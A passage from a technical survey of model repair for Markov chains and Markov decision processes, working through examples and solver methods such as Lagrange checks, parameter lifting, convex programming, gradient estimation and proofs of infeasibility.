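In 2016 Ghosh and colleagues applied this method to their seven-state lane-change chain. The learned chain already met the requirement that the car change lane or reduce speed with probability above 0.99. They then set a stricter one:

Pr>0.8 [F reducedSpeed]

The repair could change some of the transition probabilities through two unknowns, p and q. The model checker PRISM turned the requirement into this inequality:

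0.8 < 0.0001(−20000pq + 16700p + 9800q + 1817)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives:

f(p, q) = 0.1817 + 1.67p + 0.98q − 2pq

At p = q = 0 the value is 0.1817, so the unrepaired car slowed down in only about 18% of drives. The formula is a polynomial, as for any chain whose loops contain no adjustable probabilities. The positive coefficients of p and q mean that raising either from zero increases the probability of slowing down, and the term −2pq means that each has less effect when the other is larger.

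Ghosh and colleagues wrote the problem in AMPL, a language for passing optimisation problems to solvers, with p² + q² as the quantity to minimise. Their published solution is p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601.

The Lagrange condition provides a check. At a lowest-cost repair on the boundary, the rate at which each unknown adds to the cost must equal the multiplier μ times the rate at which it raises f:

2p = μ(1.67 − 2q)
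2q = μ(0.98 − 2p)

With the published values, the first equation becomes 0.7218 = 1.5498μ, so μ ≈ 0.4657. The second becomes 0.1202 = 0.2582μ, so μ ≈ 0.4655. The two values of μ agree to within rounding. At this point a small increase in p raises f six times as much as the same increase in q, which is why p changes six times as much as q.

Meeting the Lagrange condition does not prove that a repair is the cheapest, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the result of such a program as a local optimum. Here a short argument shows that it is also global. Let μ be the multiplier at the exact solution, about 0.466, and consider the function:

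h(p, q) = p² + q² − μ(f(p, q) − 0.8)

The quadratic part of h is p² + q² + 0.93pq, which is bowl-shaped, so h has a single lowest point. The two Lagrange equations are the conditions for this point, so their solution is where h is lowest. There f = 0.8, and h equals the cost of the repair. Any other repair that meets the requirement has f > 0.8, so its cost is greater than its value of h. That value is at least the minimum of h, so none of these repairs has a lower cost than the solution.

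The repair is still large, since p alone changes some transition probabilities by 0.36 or more. It probably also makes the car change lane much less often. The original car changed lane or slowed down with probability above 0.99, and slowed down with probability 0.18, so it changed lane in more than 80% of drives. If a car that has slowed down then stays in its lane, as the description of that state suggests, the repaired car changes lane in at most 20% of drives. The requirement does not cover lane changes, so nothing in the program discourages this. The program also leaves out the earlier 0.99 requirement. To be sure that the repaired chain still meets it, the engineers would have to add it as a second constraint or check the chain against it.

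### Rounding and strict inequalities

Putting the published values back into the formula gives:

0.1817 + 0.602703 + 0.058898 − 0.043380 = 0.799921

This is about 0.79992, just below the required 0.8, because of rounding. To five decimal places, the exact solution is p = 0.36095 and q = 0.06011. A repair on the boundary leaves no margin for error, so cutting both values to four places is enough to make the model violate the requirement.

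Rounding both values up, to 0.3610 and 0.0602, gives f ≈ 0.8001, which meets the requirement. But rounding up is not always safe, because if p were above 0.49, the coefficient of q would be negative and increasing q would lower the probability of slowing down.

Even without rounding, the requirement that the probability be greater than 0.8 is a strict inequality, so the problem has no exact minimiser. Because f changes smoothly, the engineers can take any repair with f slightly above 0.8 and shrink p and q a little, lowering the cost while keeping f above 0.8. The cost can get as close as they like to about 0.1339 but can't reach it, because at that cost f is at most 0.8, which fails the requirement. Solvers usually treat ">" as "≥" and return the boundary point, where f is exactly 0.8.

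The strict limits 0 < y(v) < 1 can cause the same difficulty. If the smallest change that meets a requirement is to delete a transition, the transition's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero but can't reach it.

The remedy is to give the solver a slightly stricter bound than the specification requires. The multiplier gives the approximate increase in cost in advance. Raising the bound from 0.8 to 0.801 adds about 0.466 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0005 to a cost of 0.134. The new solution is p ≈ 0.3616 and q ≈ 0.0599, and with these rounded values f is about 0.80095, which is still above 0.8.

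Engineers should also run the model checker again on the numbers they will deploy. This takes little time compared with deriving f, because the chain no longer contains unknowns. Ghosh and colleagues do not report such a check for this repair, though they report one in the same paper after changing the training data to meet a different requirement that no choice of p and q could satisfy.

### How expensive the formula is: the Kaminsky attack

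Bartocci and colleagues used their model of the Kaminsky attack, where the repair chooses the number of ports, to measure what happens in much larger chains. The original model runs in continuous time, with requests, genuine replies and guesses each arriving at a certain rate. They repaired the embedded Markov chain, which records only which event comes next. The number of ports affects the rate of correct guesses and therefore the transition probabilities.

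The size of the chain depends on how many requests the server makes. The times below are for deriving the formula with PARAM.

| Requests | States | Transitions | Time to derive f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 0.39 seconds |
| 4 | 567 | 1,759 | 1.75 seconds |
| 6 | 2,350 | 8,796 | about 2 minutes |
| 8 | 6,625 | 27,341 | about 47 minutes |
| 10 | 14,992 | 65,682 | about 528 minutes |

Bartocci and colleagues do not report running times for Ipopt, but they observed that it did not slow down on larger chains. Ipopt solves for only one number, however many states the chain has, so almost all the extra computation for larger chains comes from deriving f.

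The computation took 16 seconds for 1,237 states. From there up to 14,992 states, the time grew roughly with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the size of the chain multiplied the time by about eight. One would expect this growth from Gaussian elimination on a full table, because removing one of n states can change up to n² entries, and there are n states to remove.

The number of ports must be a whole number, and rounding it up is safe in this study because more ports always make the attack harder. After repair, the attack probabilities range from 0.045 to 0.0499, all within the limit of 0.05.

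Because extra ports have a steady effect, this repair also didn't need a formula. There are at most 65,536 port numbers, so an engineer could find the smallest sufficient number of ports by repeatedly halving the range, with about 16 ordinary model checks. A formula is more useful when several unknowns interact, as p and q do in the lane-change chain, but it also grows fastest in those cases.

### Why the formula grows

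Part of the growth comes from adding fractions. To add two fractions with different denominators, a program multiplies each numerator by the other denominator. If all the polynomials have degree D, the result can have degree 2D, and the next elimination can double it again. Ten doublings turn degree 1 into degree 1,024. Hutschenreiter and colleagues point out that the simplest forms of elimination therefore produce exponentially large polynomials.

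Most of this growth is unnecessary because the numerator and denominator share large factors. PARAM and similar tools cancel these factors after each step, which keeps the polynomials small but requires computing greatest common divisors. With one unknown, this computation is fast enough for the whole derivation to take polynomial time, but it becomes slow with two or more.

Hutschenreiter and colleagues avoid them with an old technique called one-step fraction-free elimination. Each step divides by a factor known in advance to divide exactly, so the degree grows by a fixed amount instead of doubling. If every transition probability is linear in the unknowns, no polynomial's degree exceeds the number of states.

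They tested the technique on small chains in which every state leads to every other and each transition has its own parameter. With five states and 30 parameters, it took about 2 seconds, while the two existing methods in the model checker Storm took 42 and 44. With six states and 42 parameters, it took 221 seconds, and both existing methods exceeded the 30-minute limit. With seven states, all three ran out of time. The existing methods were faster on a model of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, with 2,928 equations and only two parameters. They took about 6 seconds and the new technique took 1,272, although its implementation was a first version that did not exploit the many zeros in the table.

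The seven-state failure, set beside the 14,992 states of the Kaminsky model, suggests that the number of unknowns matters more than the number of states. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 101 terms in one unknown, 5,151 in two and about 4.6 million in four. Some formulas really do need that many. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a chain that reaches its goal only if n independent steps all avoid failure, with probability:

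(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ)

This product has only n factors, but multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ terms, which is more than a million for 20 steps. Storm therefore keeps its polynomials partly factorised.

The order of elimination also matters, because removing a state with ten predecessors and ten successors can create 100 shortcuts, while removing one with a single predecessor and successor creates only one. Finding the best order is very hard, so tools rely on rules of thumb, such as removing states with few incoming transitions first.

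These improvements have made the method practical for more models. Jansen and colleagues report a circuit model with about 300,000 states whose formula took about 90 seconds to derive. The formula had 4,640 terms, with degrees of up to 200. Because the circuit and the Kaminsky attack are different models, comparing their times does not directly measure progress, but it does show that the number of states alone is a poor predictor of how long the derivation takes. Exact formulas still generally require a lot of computation. In 2026 Chi and colleagues approximated f from sampled parameter values, citing the very high degree of the polynomials. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues developed a repair method for large Markov chains that avoids such computations.

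## Solving the problem for large Markov models

Deriving a closed formula becomes impractical once a chain has more than a few unknowns, and an MDP usually has no single formula to derive. Larger models therefore need methods that search for a repair directly. The difficulty is choosing good candidates, since checking one is fairly easy with ordinary model checkers, which can handle millions of states.

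### Why MDPs are harder than chains

A specification for an MDP normally has to hold under every policy, and a change that helps under one policy can hurt under another. Suppose a guard watches two doors and an intruder may try either. The intruder gets through the left door with probability 0.3 + v and the right door with probability 0.6 − v, where v measures how much attention the guard shifts from left to right. The specification limits the probability of a break-in to 0.5. If the intruder always tried the right door, any v of at least 0.1 would be enough. But v must also be at most 0.2, because a larger shift would let an intruder through the left door with probability above 0.5.

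The constraint therefore applies to the larger of two formulas. That maximum is lowest at v = 0.15, where both doors have a probability of 0.45. A limit of 0.4 is therefore infeasible, although the guard could meet it at either door alone. An MDP with two actions in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ policies (about 10³⁰) even if each choice depends only on the current state, which is too many to write out a formula for each.

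In 2013, Chen, Hahn and colleagues extended the least-cost problem from Markov chains to MDPs in *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*. They pointed out that the lowest-cost values may be irrational, which a solver may be unable to represent exactly, so they looked for approximate solutions.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Jansen and colleagues survey results on the feasibility problem, which is to decide whether any permitted change meets the specification. With an unlimited number of parameters, this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several unknowns has a real root. It is therefore complete for the complexity class ETR ("existential theory of the reals"). ETR contains all of NP, so a fast general method for feasibility would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

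The proof turns polynomial inequalities into chains. For example, is there an x and a y between 0 and 1 such that 2xy − x ≥ 0.25? The term −x cannot be a probability, but it equals (1 − x) − 1. Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 3 gives:

(2/3)xy + (1/3)(1 − x) ≥ 5/12

The left-hand side is the probability that a small chain reaches its goal. With probability 2/3, the chain enters a branch that needs two further steps, which succeed with probabilities x and y. Otherwise, it enters a branch that needs one further step, which succeeds with probability 1 − x. Deciding whether this chain can reach its goal with probability at least 5/12 therefore answers the original question. The chain has no loops, and its only adjustable probabilities are x, y and 1 − x, so even simple chains can be hard to repair.

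Feasibility is equally hard for MDPs, whether the specification must hold under every policy or only under one. Finding the least-cost repair is at least as hard, because it also settles whether a repair exists. Feasibility for chains can be decided in polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed, but whether the same is true for MDPs was still open in 2022. In practice, engineers can get guarantees about the global minimum when there are few parameters, but with thousands they have to accept a local optimum or any change that meets the specification.

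### Splitting the parameter space into regions

The first method of Chen and colleagues bounds the minimum cost from both sides:

1. Give each parameter a range. With two parameters, the possible values form a rectangle.
2. Ask a constraint solver whether the specification holds everywhere in the rectangle or nowhere in it.
3. If the solver can show neither, split the rectangle and test the parts.
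4. Stop when the undecided rectangles fill less than a chosen share of the space.

Every corner of a satisfying rectangle is a working repair, so the lowest cost among these corners is an upper bound on the global minimum cost. No repair lies in a violating rectangle, so the lowest cost anywhere in the other rectangles is a lower bound.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a model of a computer virus in a three-by-three network. The virus starts in one corner and chooses which neighbouring node to attack next, so its strategy is the policy. Each attack gets past a node's detection with probability 0.5 and then infects the node with probability 0.5. The specification requires that infecting the opposite corner take at least 20 attacks on average, whatever the virus's strategy. In the original model it takes 16. The repair may raise two detection probabilities, one for the "barrier" nodes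 that separate two parts of the network and one for all other nodes. The cost is the sum of the squared increases.

The model has 809 states. In two minutes, the method found increases of about 0.099 for ordinary nodes and 0.103 for barrier nodes, at a cost of 0.02044. Some rectangles stayed undecided because the virus's best strategy changes inside them.

A hand calculation gives a repair with a slightly lower cost. The virus has to infect four nodes to reach the opposite corner. If both detection probabilities rise by 0.1, an attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so infecting each node takes five attacks on average and infecting all four takes 20. The cost is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

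Jansen and colleagues describe parameter lifting, a faster way to test a rectangle. If a parameter appears in several states, the method treats each appearance as a separate unknown. In most models, the highest and lowest probabilities then occur at the ends of the parameter ranges, so the method can turn a chain into an MDP whose actions are "use the lowest value" and "use the highest value". An ordinary model checker can find these probabilities. In one example, the highest probability over a rectangle is 47/60 and the limit is 48/60, so a single check shows that every point in the rectangle satisfies the specification.

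The separate copies of a parameter may take contradictory values, which makes the test too conservative. Splitting the rectangle reduces this error, but the number of rectangles grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the dependencies between states matter little.

### Sampling with a penalty

Chen and colleagues' second approach tests individual points in the parameter space. Each point's score is its repair cost, plus a large penalty such as 10,000 if the model checker finds that the specification fails. A randomised search looks for points with low scores. In particle swarm optimisation, for example, a group of points moves through the space, and each point is drawn towards the best position it has found and the best the group has found.

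On the virus model, five particle swarm runs took between 4.4 and 6.3 seconds and found repairs with costs between 0.02000 and 0.02040. All five repairs had lower costs than the one from the region method. Two other sampling methods took up to 19 seconds and found repairs with costs between 0.0211 and 0.0270. Sampling gives no lower bound on the cost, so its results alone cannot show how close a repair is to the global minimum. It also becomes much less effective with more than about ten parameters.

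### Greedy local repair

Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, repair a chain one state at a time. Their specification limits the probability of reaching a bad state:

1. Use a model checker to compute the probability of reaching the bad state from every state.
2. If the probability from the initial state is within the limit, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a state on a likely path to the bad state, and shift some of its transition probability from more dangerous successors to safer ones.
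4. Return to step 1.

Suppose a state has one successor that leads to failure with probability 0.6 and another that leads to failure with probability 0.1. Shifting 0.2 of the transition probability from the first to the second lowers the state's probability of failure by at least 0.1. Pathak and colleagues prove that such a shift never raises the probability of failure from any state.

They also state that, when no such step remains, the probability of failure is as low as any permitted change can make it. This is not true if states share a parameter. Suppose the start leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. A fails with probability x and B with probability 1 − x. Lowering x from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the overall probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.18. But it would make B more likely to fail, so it does not count as a local repair, and the algorithm stops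 at 0.5.

The method does not minimise the repair cost. When it adjusts a state, it can favour values close to the original ones, but it ignores the cost when choosing which state to adjust.

Pathak and colleagues tested the repair method on robots that cross a grid and must enter "fatal" squares with probability at most 0.001. Repairing a chain with 65,537 states took a little over three minutes, almost all of it spent on model checking and choosing states. With about a million states, checking after every change was too slow. Checking only after every 100 changes reduced the time to about seven minutes, but the reported probability of failure was still 0.036. Repairing their largest model, a 6.5-million-state model of the Crowds protocol, took about 11 minutes and lowered the relevant probability from 0.589 to 0.332, slightly above the target of 0.323.

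### Repair on an abstraction

Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros make the Markov chain smaller before repairing it. They group its states into blocks and record the lowest and highest probability of moving from each block to every other block. To raise the probability of reaching a goal, they add one unknown, v, to the lower bounds along the shortest routes and solve for the smallest v that raises it enough. They then spread the change over the original transitions and check the result. If the check fails, they split the blocks and try again.

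In their example, a robot moves between 16 positions and must reach a green one with probability at least 0.325. With three blocks, the equations are:

x₀ = v x₁
x₁ = (2/3)x₁ + v

Here x₀ and x₁ are lower bounds on the probability of success from the first and second blocks, and the third block is the green position. Solving for x₀ gives x₀ = 3v², so v must be about 0.329.

Checking the blocks is enough to show that the full chain meets the specification. The repair may not be the smallest possible, because minimising v does not minimise the total change to the original transitions, and the solver only searches locally. The table compares the method with the same algorithm applied directly to the full chain, and gives each change as a sum of absolute values.

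| Model | States | Direct repair | Repair with blocks | Change, direct | Change, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | 4,804 | 12 h 20 min | 0.2 s | 268.8 | 268.8 |
| Dice game | 3,843 | 8 h 30 min | 0.1 s | 230.6 | 322.9 |
| Zeroconf | 3,203 | 2 h 36 min | 0.2 s | 57.6 | 2,624.8 |
| Gambler's ruin | 3,521 | 8 h 3 min | 45 min | 30.7 | 103.4 |

Splitting the blocks further can reduce the change needed, but it takes longer. On a Zeroconf model with 6,403 states, increasing the number of blocks from 5 to 3,204 reduced the change from 5,248 to 512, but took more than an hour and a half.

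### One unknown for each state

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs*, keep all the states and treat the probability of reaching the bad state from each one as an unknown in the optimisation problem, instead of combining the states' equations into a formula.

The delivery robot from the previous section shows how this works. Requiring it to deliver the parcel with probability at least 0.75 is the same as requiring it to get stuck with probability at most 0.25. Let c be the probability of getting stuck from the corridor and d the probability from the door. The constraints are:

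c ≥ (0.2 − v₁) + (0.8 + v₁)d
d ≥ (0.5 − v₂)c
c ≤ 0.25

Any values of c and d that satisfy the first two lines are at least as high as the true probabilities, so the third line guarantees that the model meets the specification. In an MDP, each action in a state adds its own inequality, so the state's unknown must be at least as high as the worst action makes it. An MDP with two actions in each of 100 states therefore needs only 200 inequalities to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

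The products v₁d and v₂c make the problem difficult because each multiplies two unknowns. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two permitted solutions is also permitted, which lets solvers find the global optimum efficiently. Products of unknowns break this rule. For example, the constraint p ≥ yz permits p = 0 with y = 1 and z = 0, and also with y = 0 and z = 1. Halfway between these solutions, yz is 0.25 but p is still 0, which violates the constraint. Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore solve a series of convex problems, each approximating the original near the current guess.

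### The convex-concave procedure

The first of their two methods rewrites each product as a difference:

yz = ½(y + z)² − ½(y² + z²)

The first term is convex, or bowl-shaped, and causes no trouble. The second is concave, so the method replaces it with its tangent at the current guess, (ŷ, ẑ). A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so the approximation is never too low. It exceeds the true product by exactly:

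½(y − ŷ)² + ½(z − ẑ)²

With a guess of (0.5, 0.5), for example, the approximation at (0.6, 0.6) is 0.37, while the true product is 0.36. Because the approximation overestimates the probability of failure, any solution to the approximate problem also satisfies the original constraints.

The approximate problem may have no solution if the guess is poor. Each state therefore gets a penalty variable that allows its constraint to be violated. The solver minimises the total penalty along with the probability of failure, and the next round uses its answer as the new guess. If all the penalties reach zero, the method has found a change that meets the requirement. It can also settle while some penalties remain, and then it has to restart from a different guess.

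Cubuktepe and colleagues add a model-checking step to each round. The model checker takes only the parameter values from the solver and computes the true probabilities. If these meet the specification, the search can stop even if some penalties are still positive. Otherwise, the true probabilities replace the solver's estimates in the next guess.

### Sequential linear programs

Their second method uses a simpler approximation:

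yz ≈ ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ

This makes every constraint linear, so each round solves a linear program, which is usually faster. But the error is (y − ŷ)(z − ẑ), which can be positive or negative. At (0.6, 0.6), the approximation is 0.35, below the true 0.36, so a solution to the linear program may violate the specification.

A trust region limits how far the probabilities may move in one round, which keeps the error small. After each round, a model checker tests the new parameters. If they bring the model closer to meeting the specification, the method accepts them and enlarges the trust region. If not, it keeps the old parameters, shrinks the region and solves again. The search ends when the model meets the specification or the region becomes tiny.

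The table gives results for some of their chains, with a time limit of 1,200 seconds. In most of these chains, the parameters are the action probabilities of a policy that cannot observe the full state.

| Model | Requirement | States | Parameters | Linear programs | Convex-concave | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | Probability ≤ 0.1 | 20,999 | 2 | 6 s | 180 s | 2 s |
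| Maze | Expected cost ≤ 5.3 | 1,303 | 590 | 7 s | 152 s | Timeout |
| Drone | Probability ≥ 0.95 | 4,179 | 1,053 | 3 s | 177 s | Timeout |
| Drone with memory | Probability ≥ 0.99 | 32,403 | 12,286 | 160 s | Timeout | Timeout |
| Satellite | Probability ≥ 0.995 | 217,561 | 10,042 | 370 s | Out of memory | Timeout |

Particle swarm optimisation was fastest with two parameters but failed in all the larger cases shown. The model-checking step also made a large difference. On an easier version of the maze, a standard sequential method without this step needed 1,047 rounds and 378 seconds, while the linear programs needed 5 rounds and 2 seconds.

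Both methods look for any change that meets the requirement and do not minimise the repair cost. They start from the middle of the parameter space, not from an existing model, and stop at the first success. The model checker confirms each success, but the search is local, so failing to find a solution does not prove that none exists. For a smaller satellite model with 231 parameters, the linear programming method reached a probability of 0.9 in 14 seconds but found no solution for 0.95 within the limit. Giving the policy some memory raised the number of parameters to 2,555, and the same method then reached 0.95 in 146 seconds.

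### Minimising the cost with geometric programs

*Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier method that does include the repair cost. It uses geometric programs, in which all unknowns are positive and the constraints may multiply them together. Taking logarithms turns products into sums and makes the problem convex. Geometric programs don't allow subtraction, so the method replaces an expression such as 1 − p with a new unknown, p̄, and adds the constraint p + p̄ ≤ 1.

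The method has two stages. The first looks for any change that satisfies the specification, and minimises 1/p + 1/p̄ to increase p and p̄ until they sum to exactly 1. The second starts from that change and solves a series of geometric programs within a trust region to lower the cost. This stage stops when a round improves the cost by less than a set amount, so the result approximates a local optimum. For an MDP, the method chooses a policy along with the changes, and the specification holds under that policy but not necessarily under every other one.

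Cubuktepe and colleagues compared this method with Chen and colleagues' sampling on a file-transfer protocol with 17,415 states, where the probability of an event had to be at most 0.9. The geometric programs took 21.9 seconds and found a repair with a cost of 0.013, while sampling took 2.4 seconds and found one with a cost of 0.064. The event's probability was 0.79 after the first repair and 0.58 after the second. Both are well below the limit, so if the cost measures distance from the original model, neither repair is even a local optimum.

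The number of parameters has little effect on this method's running time. On a 156-state model of several dice, the method took less than a second with up to eight parameters, whereas deriving the closed formula exceeded the 100-second limit with four.

### Following the gradient

A gradient lists how fast the probability or expected reward changes with each parameter, and a search can follow it in small steps. For a chain, the expected rewards x satisfy the linear equations x = Ax + b, where A holds the transition probabilities between states that do not end the run and b the expected immediate rewards. Differentiating these equations gives another set of linear equations for the gradient. Solving them gives the exact gradient, but it requires storing the whole chain and becomes slow when there are many states and parameters.

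*Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, October 2026) avoids this by estimating the gradient from simulated runs of the chain. For each run, the method adds up the derivatives of the log-probabilities of the steps and multiplies the total by the reward at the end of the run. It then averages the results over many runs.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for getting stuck. In the unrepaired model, each successful trip down the corridor has probability 0.8, so it adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 to the derivative for v₁. A run that delivers the parcel on its second visit to the door contributes 2.5, and a run that gets stuck contributes nothing. The average over all runs is about 1.39, which matches the derivative of the closed formula. Gall and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased if runs end with probability 1 and some regularity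 conditions hold.

Simulation time depends on the length of the runs and not directly on the number of states. On randomly generated chains with about 260,000 states and 100 parameters, an exact solver took more than 200 seconds to compute one gradient. With a million simulated runs, the estimator was much faster and had a relative error of about 1.3%. Gall and colleagues also ran complete searches on 100 chains with 5,000 states and 100 parameters each. Within 100 seconds, their estimator improved the reward far more than the exact solvers, which completed only a few steps. Early on, the reward improved fastest with 10 or 100 runs per step, because many rough steps helped more than a few precise ones.

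These tests did not include the convex methods, and the searches maximised a reward without any repair cost. Engineers could add the cost to the objective, but the search would still find only a local optimum. Rare failures also make repair harder. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 simulated runs will usually contain none, and the estimated gradient of the failure probability will then be zero. Simulation also cannot prove that the final model meets its specification, so a model checker still has to examine the whole chain.

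## When no permitted change is enough

If a repair problem is infeasible, engineers have to change the problem. They can permit other changes to the model, relax the requirement or correct the training data. But they first need to know that the problem is infeasible, and a solver's failure to find a repair does not prove that.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Bartocci and colleagues illustrate infeasibility with a small Markov chain that has one adjustable parameter, v, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The probability of eventually reaching either of two marked states is:

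f(v) = (8v² + 2) / (4v² + 3)

This function has its minimum, 2/3, at v = 0, and rises towards 1 on both sides.

Suppose the specification requires a probability of at least 0.9. A repair exists, because f(0.4) ≈ 0.901. But f is flat at v = 0, the unrepaired model, so a solver that starts there and uses only the slope has no direction to follow and may stop without a solution.

Solvers of this kind can therefore report a feasible problem as infeasible. Ghosh and colleagues used the language AMPL, whose default solver is MINOS. *MINOS and QUADMINOS*, by Murtagh, Saunders and colleagues, describes MINOS as designed to find locally optimal solutions. The documentation on Netlib, an online library of numerical software, lists "infeasible problem (or bad starting guess)" among the solver's messages.

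### Proving infeasibility with multipliers

Now suppose the same chain must reach the marked states with probability at most 0.6. No value of v achieves this, because the minimum probability is 2/3. The minimum is harder to find with many parameters, so Bartocci and colleagues use a Lagrange dual argument, which combines the constraints into a single contradiction.

The guard with two doors from the previous section gives a simple example. If the limit for both doors is 0.4, the constraints are:

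0.3 + v ≤ 0.4
0.6 − v ≤ 0.4

Adding them gives 0.9 ≤ 0.8, which is false for every v, so no v satisfies both.

In general, each constraint can be written as h(v) ≤ 0 and given a non-negative weight. If v satisfies every constraint, the weighted sum of the h(v) is at most zero. So if some choice of weights makes the sum positive for every v, no repair exists. The dual problem is to find such weights.

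For Bartocci and colleagues' chain, the trust constraint is f(v) − b ≤ 0, where b is the required bound. The limits on v add v − 0.5 < 0 and −v − 0.5 < 0. Give the trust constraint the weight λ₀ and each limit the weight λ₁. The two limits always add up to −1, so the lowest value of the weighted sum is:

λ₀(2/3 − b) − λ₁

With b = 0.6, λ₀ = 1 and λ₁ = 0.01, this is about 0.057, which is positive, so the problem is infeasible. Suitable weights exist for every b below 2/3. The original chain, with v = 0, already has the lowest probability that the permitted changes allow.

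The argument works in only one direction, because an infeasible problem may have no such weights. Suppose a chain tosses the same biased coin twice, and both "two heads" and "two tails" must have probability at least 0.3. If v is the probability of heads, the constraints are v² ≥ 0.3 and (1 − v)² ≥ 0.3, so v and 1 − v must both be at least 0.548, which is impossible. But whatever the weights, the weighted sum is negative for v close to 0 or close to 1, so the dual argument fails. Splitting the range of v at 0.5 proves infeasibility instead, because two heads have probability at most 0.25 when v ≤ 0.5, and two tails have probability at most 0.25 when v ≥ 0.5.

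### The lane-change requirement

In 2016, Ghosh and colleagues reported that their lane-change model could not meet this requirement:

Pr<0.1 [F reducedSpeed]

The unrepaired probability is 0.1817, but setting p = −0.05 and q = 0 in the paper's own formula gives 0.0982, which would meet the requirement. The paper's only stated bound is that the repaired transition probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and the formula alone does not show whether these values of p and q violate it.

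The formula can be rearranged as:

(0.49 − p)(0.11 + q) + (0.49 − p)(0.22 + q) + (0.02 + 2p)

This suggests that the car starts moving left with probability 0.49 − p, starts moving right with the same probability, and otherwise stays in its lane. It then slows down with probability 0.11 + q if it started moving left, 0.22 + q if it started moving right, and 1 if it stayed in its lane. The example drives that Ghosh and colleagues list in SRI's patent application give the same 0.11 and 0.22 if one weight, printed as 98, should be 9.8.

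If this reconstruction is right, p = −0.05 would make the probability of staying in the lane −0.08, so the bound does exclude it. The lowest possible p is −0.01. Whether the requirement is infeasible then depends on which transition q changes, which the paper does not state. The 0.11 consists of 0.10 for slowing down directly and 0.01 for first returning to the original lane. If q changes the 0.01, the probability of slowing down cannot fall below 0.155, so the requirement is infeasible. If q changes the 0.10, the probability can fall to about 0.065, so a repair exists.

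In the patent application, Ghosh and colleagues then gave every transition its own parameter, and model repair succeeded. The obstacle was therefore the restriction to p and q, not the chain's structure.

### Changing the graph

Some requirements cannot be met by changing transition probabilities, however large the changes. If no path leads to the goal, the probability of reaching it is zero, and the standard definition of repair does not allow new transitions that could create a path. *Model Repair Revamped* removes this restriction by letting engineers list alternative destinations for a transition.

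One example is a chain with five states, numbered 0 to 4, that must reach state 4 with probability at least 0.1. The repair sets where two transitions lead. One leaves state 0 and can go to state 2 or 3. The other is shared by states 2 and 3 and can go to state 2 or 4. The cost is the number of reachable states plus the number of transitions out of them.

| First choice | Second choice | Probability of reaching state 4 | Cost |
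|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

The least-cost repair has a cost of 10. With a budget of 9, the problem would be infeasible.

Twenty choices with two options each give about a million chains, so *Model Repair Revamped* describes two ways to avoid checking them individually. One combines the whole family of chains into an MDP and computes a lower and an upper bound that hold for every chain's probability. If the requirement is a probability of at most 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.2, no chain meets it. If the bounds are inconclusive, the method splits the family and repeats the check on each part.

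The other method checks one chain at a time. When a chain fails, a model checker extracts a fragment that is enough to cause the failure, and the method discards every other chain with the same fragment. If it discards the whole family, this proves that no repair exists. Both methods can take a long time, because deciding whether any chain in the family meets the requirement is NP-complete.

Engineers can also add states. Ghosh and colleagues describe a car controller that switches directly from driving fast to stopping. A repair could insert a state in which the car slows down. In their patent, the user can also adjust the requirement and try again when no modification works.

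### Softening the requirement

A slack variable measures how far a model falls short of its specification. With a slack ζ ≥ 0 and a penalty weight C, the constraint f(v) ≥ b becomes:

minimise g(v) + Cζ
subject to f(v) ≥ b − ζ

This problem has a solution even when the original is infeasible, but the solution depends on C. The two-try machine from the first section needs a success probability of 0.995 but can reach only 0.9936 if the hardware limits p′ to 0.92. If C is at least 6.25, the softened problem gives p′ = 0.92 with a slack of 0.0014. If C is 5 or less, the penalty is too small to justify any change, so p′ stays at 0.9.

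A low penalty can also cause an avoidable violation. Without the hardware limit, a repair exists at p′ ≈ 0.929. But with C = 6, the solution to the softened problem is p′ ≈ 0.917, where the machine succeeds with probability 0.9931. The solver returns the repair that meets the original requirement only if the penalty is at least as high as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is about 7.1 here.

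Ghosh and colleagues use slack variables of this kind when they repair reward functions. A positive slack means the model still violates its specification, so someone has to decide whether the shortfall is acceptable. In the example of the guard and two doors, the two slacks must add up to at least 0.1 for every v. Shifting the guard's attention cannot avoid this, so the owners have to accept a higher limit for at least one door.

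### Finding the requirement that binds

When a repair exists but its cost is high, the multipliers show which requirement to reconsider. Suppose the limits are 0.45 for the left door and 0.5 for the right, and the cost is v². The least-cost repair is v = 0.1, which leaves the left door at 0.4, within its limit. The left door's multiplier is zero, so relaxing its limit would not reduce the cost. The right door's multiplier is 0.2, so raising its limit by 0.01 would reduce the total cost of 0.01 by about 0.002.

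For infeasible problems, some solvers look for a small set of constraints that cannot all hold together. SAS's *The Nonlinear Programming Solver* includes an example with these three constraints, where none of the variables may be negative:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10
x₁ + x₃ ≤ 4
x₂ + x₃ ≤ 5

Adding the last two shows that x₁ + x₂ is at most 9, which contradicts the first. The same example has a constraint containing x₁², but the solver ignores nonlinear constraints in this search. This is a serious limitation for Markov models, whose trust constraints are usually nonlinear.

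*Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification* uses multipliers to explain the cost of repairing a decision, such as the output levels of power stations. It changes a model's output and leaves its parameters alone. Given a decision u₀, it finds the least-cost adjustment δ:

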